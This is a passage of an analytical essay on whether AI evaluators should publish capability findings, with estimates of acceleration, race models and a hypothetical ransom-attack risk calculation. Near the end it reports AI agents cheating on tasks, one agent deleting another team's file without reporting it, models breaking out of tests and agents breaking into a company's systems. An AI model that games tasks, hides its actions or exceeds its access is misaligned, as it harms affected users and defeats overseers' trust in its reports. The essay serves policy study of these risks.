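The argument for a pause is stronger if theft is the main danger. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. An adversary two years from finding a method on its own could steal it in a day, and every new result gives a thief more to take. Even if discoveries spread, as Goldwasser points out, a pause could delay that while people replace vulnerable systems. The risk of theft depends largely on how well the companies guard their findings, which outsiders can't judge.

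The NSA and Goldwasser may disagree less in practice than they appear to. The NSA's request would reportedly have allowed a small team to continue, and Goldwasser also wants coordination with the agency. A small team is easier to protect, but it would probably find less and would exclude most of the outside cryptographers whose scrutiny she values. There is less reason to accept those losses as organisations move to the new standards, because a stolen method would then work against fewer of their systems.

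## Measuring the acceleration against what companies and the public already do

An evaluator who withholds a finding slows AI down only if nobody else would soon have published it. Barnes's test for her own team relied on this point. She thought evaluators need not be too concerned as long as their work to enhance models was a small fraction of what AI companies and the public were doing, though she didn't say how small.

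### Turning the test into an estimate

An estimate needs three numbers. Let L be how many days earlier a result reaches people who did not already know it. Let s be the share of the relevant work that those people do, and r the share of the gained time that lasts. The lasting acceleration, A, is then roughly

A = L × s × r

Suppose a published scaffold saves 30 days for startups that do 2% of the world's work on agents, and half of that gain lasts. The acceleration is 30 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.3 days, or about seven hours. If the developers who lacked the scaffold did half of the world's work on agents, the acceleration would be 7.5 days. The formula makes the crude assumption that each group contributes to progress in proportion to its work, but it shows that an evaluator needs to find out how much time the scaffold saves, how much of the work is done by developers who lacked it, and how much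 of the gain lasts.

L depends on how soon somebody else would have published the same thing. BabyAGI appeared within two weeks of AutoGPT, so L is probably days or weeks for an idea that many people are close to having. For findings about a leading model, L has a rough upper limit of about a year. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures, so a hobbyist can usually find out at home within about a year what an evaluator reports today. A method that nobody else is looking for could stay unknown for longer.

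Estimating s requires working out who is still uninformed. When METR released its elicitation guidelines, it expected leading AI companies to have better agents already, so s was probably small. For misuse, the number of uninformed people is a more useful measure than their share of the work, because a single capable criminal can do serious damage.

### METR's budget and OpenAI's

Spending gives a first idea of how large evaluators are relative to AI companies. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. METR's commitments over six months equal about 0.34% of OpenAI's costs for that quarter.

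The comparison is loose because METR raised its money over six months, while OpenAI's costs cover three, and donors' commitments may pay for several years of work. OpenAI's adjusted loss also excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Including it lowers the ratio to 0.30%.

The comparison with Anthropic is closer, because its share-sale filing covers the six months to June 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which imply costs of about $17 billion. METR's commitments were 0.42% of those costs, or 0.8% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure.

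Much of a company's spending doesn't improve its models. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates computing for research from other computing, such as serving customers, but covers only Anthropic and two Chinese companies. Even if only a tenth of OpenAI's costs went to improving models, METR's commitments would equal about 3.4% of that amount. METR doesn't spend all its money on drawing out abilities, since the new funds will also pay for testing companies' monitoring systems and investigating incidents. But AI companies give METR free model access, so its cash understates its resources.

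If influence were proportional to spending, a 0.34% share would account for a little over one day of a year's progress. The total for the field would be higher because it includes many other evaluators, including AISI and the companies' own teams.

### Why a cheap idea can matter more than an expensive one

Unlike a chip, which only one company can use at a time, a published idea is available to everyone. The discoverers of step-by-step prompting spent almost nothing to try it on GPT-3, and companies later spent heavily on training models to reason at length. METR's time-horizon chart likewise reached investors who control far more money than METR does. A group with 0.3% of the spending could therefore have much more than 0.3% of the influence, or less if it mostly publishes what companies already know.

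One way to avoid this problem is to measure a method by how much ordinary progress would produce the same gain. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same performance a year later with a sixth of the computation. Together, these estimates imply that the effective computation behind the best models grows about thirtyfold a year.

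Suppose that an evaluator publishes a trick that makes computation go 10% further. At the combined rate, the industry makes that much progress in

365 × ln(1.1) / ln(30) ≈ 10 days

So the trick would speed up progress by about ten days if every company adopted it and none had it already. If only developers doing 2% of the work needed it, the gain would be about five hours. Even tripling effective computation, far more than an evaluator is likely to achieve by adjusting prompts, would speed up progress by only about four months.

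These rates are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Epoch AI's figure together imply that computation and efficiency contribute about equally to progress, while *My picture of the present in AI* attributes only perhaps 20% to 40% of it to training computation and spending on data. The more progress depends on ideas, the less reassuring evaluators' small budgets are.

Efficiency also improves at a different rate for people who are catching up. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the computation needed to match an existing model's abilities may fall about 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from including a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of computation to compensate for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily improve on those. But the higher rate may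 still be relevant to a small startup or a criminal, who only needs to match existing abilities. If catching up is that fast, an evaluator's published method saves such people less time.

### Days lost now and regained later

The share of the gain that lasts, r, is the hardest input to estimate. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) argues that some of the time lost to acceleration is regained later. If few people are working on agents, someone who improves them today makes the easy discoveries. When more money arrives later, fewer easy discoveries are left, so progress is slower than it would have been.

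Call the regained fraction c, for clawback, so that r = 1 − c. Christiano also thought that a day is worth more when AI is more powerful. Suppose that a later day is worth v times a day now. Speeding up AI by one day then costs one day and returns c days, each worth v, so the net effect, measured in present days, is

net effect = c × v − 1

Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 for agents and v was 2, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does neither good nor harm. He was open to values of c from 0 to 0.9. At c = 0, no time is regained and the net effect is −1, a full day lost. At c = 0.9, the net effect is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = +0.8, so speeding up AI by a day is as good as gaining 0.8 of a day.

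| Fraction regained (c) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano had two reasons for thinking that v was above 1. First, researchers can study dangerous behaviour better when they have systems that show it, and he expected many more of them to work on the problem as the danger grew. Second, governments respond to what AI can already do. He thought one more day for policy in 2023 was much better than two more days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. He mentions the objection that most useful policy research comes from altruists who would work on AI whether or not it looked dangerous yet, but he didn't find this plausible because the amount and quality of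 research had grown.

The fraction c can also be negative, which means that a day's acceleration now brings powerful AI more than a day closer. Christiano reasoned that c must average zero across everything that contributes to AI, because moving all of it forward by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. So if c is positive for some kinds of progress, it must be negative for others. He expected c to be above zero for software and well below zero for better and more plentiful chips. More chips make it easier to try new ideas, for example, so software improves faster too.

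AI that helps to build AI could have the same effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. If a better agent speeds up the research behind the next one, an early gain compounds. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers two possible explanations for a sudden jump in the ability of Anthropic's models. The company may have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount, which brings future abilities forward at a rate it can't sustain. Or AI may have made its researchers so much more productive that a feedback loop has begun. The first explanation implies a high c and the second a negative one.

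The guesses for 2023 may not suit an evaluator deciding what to publish today. Christiano's rule was that c is high in neglected areas and low or negative in crowded ones. Agents are now among the industry's main products, so c for an improvement in agents has probably fallen. The value of v may have fallen too, because v compares later days with present ones, and present days now matter more. Models can already break into simulated company networks and governments are responding, so a day lost in 2026 is one of the more valuable days that Christiano wanted to save. The value of v stays near 2 only if time keeps growing in value as AI improves.

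Even in 2023 he thought better agents might help safety for other reasons, but he would "strongly discourage" anyone from speeding them up to make AI safer. The model also applies only to general preparation. If a criminal gets a method six months early and uses it to empty someone's bank account, slower progress later doesn't return the money.

### Whether more excitement still buys speed

Christiano expected publicity to have diminishing returns. He thought the people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing hard enough to run short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so exciting more people would add proportionally less. He also said that progress depends on many things, and that if everyone were right about what speeds it up, those causes would together explain "way more than 100%" of the variation in progress.

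Investment since then shows that in 2023 the industry was far from the limit of what it could raise. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing that year and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a roughly 90-fold increase in the annual rate. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off part of the boom. Epoch AI estimates that additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023. A striking demonstration could evidently still attract a great deal of money, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were products people could use, and an evaluator's report is a much weaker stimulus.

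Growth in new capacity has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. That fits Christiano's prediction but doesn't by itself show that an extra dollar has less effect, and prices are better evidence. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were the main cause. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion that year and still fall short of demand. When customers already want more chips than manufacturers can supply, some of the additional money raises prices instead of producing more computation. Anthropic's third-quarter results show how much a company will pay to avoid waiting. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing and went from an operating profit to a loss (Rijo, *Anthropic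 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

The main weakness in Christiano's argument as applied to 2026 is that a leading company can still grow faster than the industry during the shortage by taking capacity from others. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and could reach 80% within five. As long as their share can keep growing, greater investor enthusiasm for these two companies can speed them up, even if the number of chips in the world stays the same.

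Money is less clearly a limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. So Christiano was too quick to list investment among the scarce resources. If companies can already raise what they need, a chart that makes investors keener will change little. That may not last long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and investors' enthusiasm would matter more.

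Growth on this scale should be hard to repeat in the longer run. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the leading companies have absorbed most of the available computation, keeping up fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Spending money early then brings the slowdown forward, which is the kind of offsetting effect that Christiano had in mind.

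Progress in AI abilities has shown no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. The clawback could still be real, because progress might have sped up even more without the early investment. But anyone who uses a high value of c is assuming an effect that nobody has yet measured.

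### Where a small fraction misleads

Barnes's test works best for general progress, where many companies are doing the same thing. For a neglected dangerous skill, an evaluator's spending should be compared with what others spend on that skill, not with the industry's total spending. Suppose companies and the public spend $5 million a quarter on getting models to copy themselves onto stolen servers, and an evaluator spends another $5 million. The evaluator's spending is about 0.02% of OpenAI's quarterly costs but half of all spending on the skill. If the evaluator publishes its methods, it could cause much of the progress in that skill.

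General training complicates this example, because a model that becomes better at programming also becomes better at copying itself. An evaluator could do half of the targeted work and still cause much less than half of the improvement. Evaluators can check this by testing an ordinary new model with a simple public scaffold. If it does as well as last year's model did with the evaluator's special methods, general progress has caught up, and the methods gave a lead of about a year. If it still does much worse, models may show the skill only when someone uses those methods.

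Small contributions also add up. If 100 organisations each account for 0.3% of progress, each passes the test, but together they account for 30%. The combined effect could be smaller than the sum because their publications may overlap, and Christiano's complaint about explaining more than 100% of progress is a reason not to add up everyone's estimates uncritically. But evaluators tend to follow similar rules, so an evaluator deciding whether a type of result is safe to publish should consider what would happen if they all published it.

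The test also sets no limit on the total amount of harm. OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, so an evaluator could triple its own contribution every year and still be adding the same fraction of OpenAI's spending. People who think AI companies are moving dangerously fast have little reason to accept those companies' speed as the standard for everyone else.

An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose that publishing a result raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Almost every reader does nothing harmful, and in nearly every year nobody would notice a difference. Expected deaths would still rise by ten a year. That increase matters far more than whether the report sped up general progress by an hour or a day.

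### Judging misuse one threat at a time

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that suits these cases better. It was designed to assess how much releasing an open-weight model adds to the risk from technologies that people can already use. An analyst identifies a specific threat, then estimates how much of it already exists and how well current defences work. The analyst next looks for evidence of the added, or marginal, risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The paper found that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for many kinds of misuse.

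The same steps apply to publishing an evaluation. In this hypothetical example, an evaluator has written a scaffold that makes open-weight hacking agents more effective and is deciding whether to release it with a report. The numbers below are invented, except where the text gives a source.

The threat is that criminals with a foothold in a small company's network use an agent to take over the rest and demand a ransom. Suppose 20 groups already do this with open models, and each attacks ten networks a month. Suppose also that their agents would succeed in 10% of attempts against an undefended network, which is how often Kimi K3 finished AISI's simulated one. That would mean 20 takeovers a month without defences, or 10 if existing defences stop half of them.

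The new scaffold raises the success rate to 15%, so the same 200 attempts would produce 30 takeovers a month without defences and 15 with them. Ten of those 15 would have happened anyway, so the marginal risk is five takeovers a month. But the report may also attract newcomers. If ten more groups start, the 30 groups would make 300 attempts a month, which would produce 45 takeovers without defences and 22.5 with them. The marginal risk would then be 12.5 takeovers a month, mostly because of the publicity.

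The acceleration lasts until criminals could have done as well without the scaffold. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. If the scaffold lifts an open model to the level of today's best closed ones, newer open models should reach that level without it in about six months. That gives a total of about 75 extra takeovers.

Defenders can read the report too. Suppose it helps them stop three quarters of attacks instead of half. With 30 groups, about 11 takeovers a month succeed, barely more than the original 10. If no new groups had joined, the number would fall to 7.5, and publishing the scaffold would have made companies safer. So the decision whether to publish depends heavily on how many new groups the report attracts and how quickly small companies act on it. An evaluator can't learn either of these by measuring only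 how much the scaffold improves the agent.

There is little real data on the existing level of harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, despite the launch of Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring about hacking in general, but a poll of individuals provides little evidence about ransom attacks on companies and could miss a small increase.

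The framework can understate the total effect when analysts use it repeatedly. If each of ten publications raises the number of successful attacks by 10%, each looks minor compared with the one before, but together they multiply the number by about 2.6. Analysts would see the total if they compared every new release with a fixed starting year as well as with the previous month. For an attack that has never happened, such as one with an engineered pathogen, there is no count to start from, so the estimate depends on expert judgement about how many people would try and which step is stopping them.

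## Whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the acceleration

An evaluator who has estimated how much a report would speed up AI still has to weigh that against the good the report would do. Paul Christiano made the case for publishing in 2023, when he urged ARC Evals to share more of its work. He was mostly worried about AI systems escaping human control, so he said little about criminals.

### Why more people should know what AI can do

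Christiano argued that developers take precautions only against dangers they know about. For example, how much a company should spend on protecting a model from theft depends mainly on how much harm the stolen model could do. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little. Even a cautious company can make this mistake, perhaps by wrongly assuming that its model can't tell a test from real use.

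He also thought governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. He expected evidence about capabilities to matter more for policy than for investment or researchers' interest, unless an alarming incident came first.

Outsiders also learn more from a published result than insiders do. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, while legislators and scientists in other fields mostly don't. Publishing should therefore inform the people who might demand precautions more than the people who are building AI. This argument is weaker because many investors are outsiders too, as the argument over METR's chart showed.

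Secrecy may also fail to keep information from rivals. A participant in a later online discussion had once feared that announcing milestones would spur rivals, but now thought they would race as hard as they could anyway, and noted that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Another participant replied that American AI companies probably don't spy on each other that well, and that openness about internal models could speed up competitors a great deal by showing them which research to pursue and helping them raise money.

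Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, but called this "a wild guess". If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, his ratio would mean that acceleration added back 2% to 4%. His estimate of the harm is low partly because he believed that much of the time lost to acceleration is regained later. The guess covers sharing information in general, so the ratio could be much worse for a single report that included a working method.

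### The unilateralist's curse

Christiano accepted that a small group shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk, and he believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tested a similar belief that September. She wanted to fund better measurements of what language-model agents could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought it would do more good than harm by convincing people that such AI might arrive soon, if that was true, and by making it possible to require precautions once models reached certain abilities.

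Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all care only about the common good, some will overestimate the action's value, and it takes only one of them to go ahead. In the late 1970s, for instance, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publishing.

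Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate the curse with a simple model. Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action does harm. Each person's estimate of V includes a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of that error. The chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful action as good is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

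Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Then one person has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and more than 99% with thirty.

One remedy is for each person to act only if the benefits look well above zero. Another is to vote. If five people in this example follow the majority, they take the harmful action about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any of them can act alone. Cotra's survey was an informal vote, meant to find out whether most informed people would want to stop her.

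### What the 30 respondents thought

Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and four pages on the projects she expected to fund. Thirty replied. Eleven considered the funding positive and fourteen leaned positive. Four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose the most negative answer.

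Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea immediately, eleven felt torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no strong instinct. Many of those who ended up in favour had evidently taken the risk of acceleration seriously.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. A bigger problem than the missing replies is that Cotra herself chose whom to ask. She tried to include academics, AI company employees, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI. But all of them had made careers in the same small field, and her email told them her own opinion before they answered.

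Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote in such cases to people able to take the action can exclude those who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was wrong. It can also exclude millions who would bear the consequences. Cotra's survey went beyond people who could fund such work, but it did not include the general public.

A vote also cancels out errors only to the extent that people make them independently. Twenty-five respondents rated the independence of their views four or five out of five, but people who read the same essays and work with one another can still share a mistake. If they all overestimated how strongly governments would respond to evidence, polling more people from the same group wouldn't have corrected the error.

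Cotra is married to Christiano, one of the survey's respondents, and for that reason she barred ARC Evals from applying for the money. The survey is good evidence that she was not acting against her field's view, but much weaker evidence that the view was right.

The respondents were judging measures of general ability, which may be harder to defend than tests for specific dangers. One respondent, Jonathan Uesato, was even more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations because they focused more on safety and did less to advance AI in general. In November, *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) invited applications for both benchmarks of agents and studies of AI's effects, including randomised trials and expert forecasts.

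### A warning that nobody can act on

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, answered that he had no idea whether the funding would do good. He accepted that some knowledge of what AI can do was probably necessary, but thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and make people feel safer than they were. He thought even accurate tests might not help, because he knew of no workable plan for what to do if they showed that AI had become dangerous.

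Soares expected developers either to carry on despite the warning signs, perhaps adjusting their models until the signs disappeared, or to realise they were in deep trouble, slow down drastically and switch to a different approach to AI. Evaluations would do little good if developers carried on, so he wanted people to start work immediately on hard limits to AI capabilities and on alternative approaches.

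If Soares is right, Christiano's ratio is too high, because the benefits depend on somebody using the information while the acceleration happens either way. On Christiano's figures, the benefits would still equal the harm if the response did only a tenth to a fifth as much good as he assumed, but Soares thought the useful response might be close to zero. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, an online discussion, one participant similarly could not see benchmarks leading people to coordinate a response, because safety researchers raise the alarm and "the people with the actual power continue to ignore them".

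Since then, some of those people have said they want to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. So influential people do want to respond, which counts against Soares's more pessimistic prediction. But the tools the letter asks for still have to be built, and in that respect his doubt about a workable plan still holds.

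Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive but objected to funding research that would itself produce more capable agents. He thought slowing AI down was good and was not persuaded that humanity was better placed to handle powerful AI now than it would be later. Spending $5 million to train a leading model on many game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably good. A funder can follow his advice without deciding whether governments will listen, because it concerns how to split the budget between building agents and measuring them.

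### When rivals learn that they are close

Publishing can also change how carefully developers work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a race between two states to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability, x, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so a state's performance is k = x − s. The chance that the first state wins is

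P = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is a matter of luck. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, about 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50.

Only the winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both states.

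In this model, revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to reduce safety to get ahead if they discover they are almost level. In an extremely decisive race, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1, so if it wins, there is a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9 or more, it takes no risk.

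In a less decisive race, cutting corners is less likely to change who wins, so even states that know they are evenly matched take more care. Secrecy can then be more dangerous than openness, because a state that knows only that its own capability is low takes risks to keep up with a rival whose capability it doesn't know. In the main example, with η at 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6.

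The missile and space races of the 1950s illustrate both effects. Secrecy made the missile race worse. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Openness sped up the space race. When the Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Americans saw how close the contest was and hurried to catch up. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

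The model covers only how rivals change their own precautions. In the model, disclosure doesn't give either state a better method or more money, and no regulator or safety researcher learns anything from it. The model therefore leaves out the acceleration that evaluations can cause and most of the benefits that Christiano described. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

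Nobody has measured m for AI. Leads have been short so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated network within weeks, and neither company has won anything permanent. But the race could become much more decisive if AI takes over AI research and a small lead starts to grow by itself. Publishing evidence that two companies are nearly tied would then be more dangerous than it is now.

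Some experimental evidence supports the worry about rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race kept making unsafe choices even when they faced a substantial private risk, though less often when that risk was high. This result may not carry over to companies, because a board has more at stake than the players of a game and answers to more people.

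### Warnings that lower the risk even if a rival speeds up

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models the case in which a company finds a danger and a public warning also reveals that it may be ahead. Each warning lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident by σ. If a rival responds by speeding up its research, the chance rises by d. When x is the probability that the rival does so, the warning changes the risk of an accident by

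d × x − σ

In Ding's numerical example, σ is 3 percentage points and d is 4. The warning therefore makes everyone safer unless the rival is more than 75% likely to speed up.

If a company's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of an accident, it will issue the warning only if it expects the risk to fall on balance. If the warning also brings publicity or a subsidy, the company may issue it for that reward even when it expects the risk to rise. In the example, a large enough reward makes the rival certain to speed up and raises the overall risk. This is a reason to care whether an announcement is partly marketing, even when every claim in it is true.

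Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's schedule. But rivals sometimes react quickly to news. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Openness may also help companies to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if that risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can gain a lead before its rival notices and responds. Published tests of unreleased models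 would reduce that head start, but tests of products already on sale would add little.

### What happened to the predictions of 2023

Christiano was not very worried about information that helped people build agents, because he thought agents were a safe way to build powerful AI. An agent like AutoGPT broke a goal into steps that people could read, and chose steps that a person would probably approve of. He thought agents could become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, where an AI gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

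A commenter disagreed and expected developers to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning in complicated environments. This means rewarding a model for the final result and letting it find its own way there. The commenter thought such agents would be hard to check and that this would be among the worst ways for AI to develop. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to how well agents worked.

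The commenter was closer to right. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, with large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Models of this type drove the faster progress that Epoch AI found. Christiano correctly expected step-by-step reasoning and tool use to matter more and more, but he did not expect rewarding final results to contribute so much.

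Serious reward hacking also appeared before agents were as useful as people. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tasks that METR couldn't settle on an estimate of its time horizon.

AISI found attempted cheating, which it defined as any shortcut that went outside the task or broke its rules, in every model it checked. In 475 runs per model, the cheating rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that newer models cheat less. When AISI later asked the models about what they had done, they called it wrong less than half the time.

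More recent results suggest that training can reduce the problem. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

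Such large differences fit AISI's conclusion that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how developers train a model, not just by the model's ability (quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). But a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks doesn't mean a model would behave as well in a hacking test, where AISI measured higher rates.

These results weaken Christiano's argument for being relaxed about better agents, but they hardly affect his argument for telling people what agents can do, which never depended on agents being safe. If anything, they strengthen that second argument, because governments and customers learned about the cheating largely from published evaluations.

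### Decisions that followed an evaluation

The best evidence that evaluations change decisions comes from companies acting on their own results. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because, after testing it, the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The following year its tests led it to keep Mythos Preview off the market. Anthropic had both sets of results before it published anything, so these decisions are stronger evidence for the benefits of testing than for the benefits of publishing.

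AI companies privately told officials about the cryptography discoveries in the summer of 2026, and the government reportedly asked for a pause before the public knew anything, so its response didn't need publication either. A private warning can evidently reach people with power without publicly alerting rivals. However, outsiders then have to trust that officials and companies are acting in the public interest.

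A published result may have made OpenAI more careful. Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted security professionals special access to its models. But the programme had been running since February, as Ding points out, so OpenAI may have already planned the expansion.

An incident seems to have persuaded policymakers in Washington more than test scores have. Members of Congress demanded urgent action after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In 2023, Christiano expected evidence about capabilities to be extremely important for policy unless major warning shots came first. Models have since broken out of their tests and attacked real companies, so a published score may add less to the political debate than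 he hoped. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating leading models but decided not to release it, which will make it harder for outsiders to trace later decisions to particular results.

The clearest link between published results and a law is in California. In June 2025 an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom reported growing evidence that AI could help novices make weapons of mass destruction, relying partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their own models. State senator Scott Wiener then revised his AI safety bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The experts could not have cited the companies' results as evidence if the companies had shown them only to the government. The results didn't give Wiener the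 idea of regulating such risks, because he had been trying to do so since early 2024, before the results existed.

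## Deciding what to publish

An evaluator can release or withhold each part of an evaluation separately, and some parts are much more dangerous to release than others. For example, the experts whose report shaped California's law needed to know what companies had found from testing their models, but they didn't need the prompts, the code or the models' answers.

### The parts of an evaluation

| What the evaluator can release | Main hazard | What outsiders lose without it |
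|---|---|---|
| The fact that a test took place | Idea hazard: rivals learn that a model exists or that somebody takes an ability seriously | Any reason to ask what the test found |
| The result | Idea hazard if the ability is new, attention hazard if people can already use it | The warning itself |
| The tasks | Data hazard: companies can train on them | A way to judge whether the test measures the threat |
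| The transcripts | Data hazard: they record each step that worked | Evidence of whether a failure was real and whether the model cheated |
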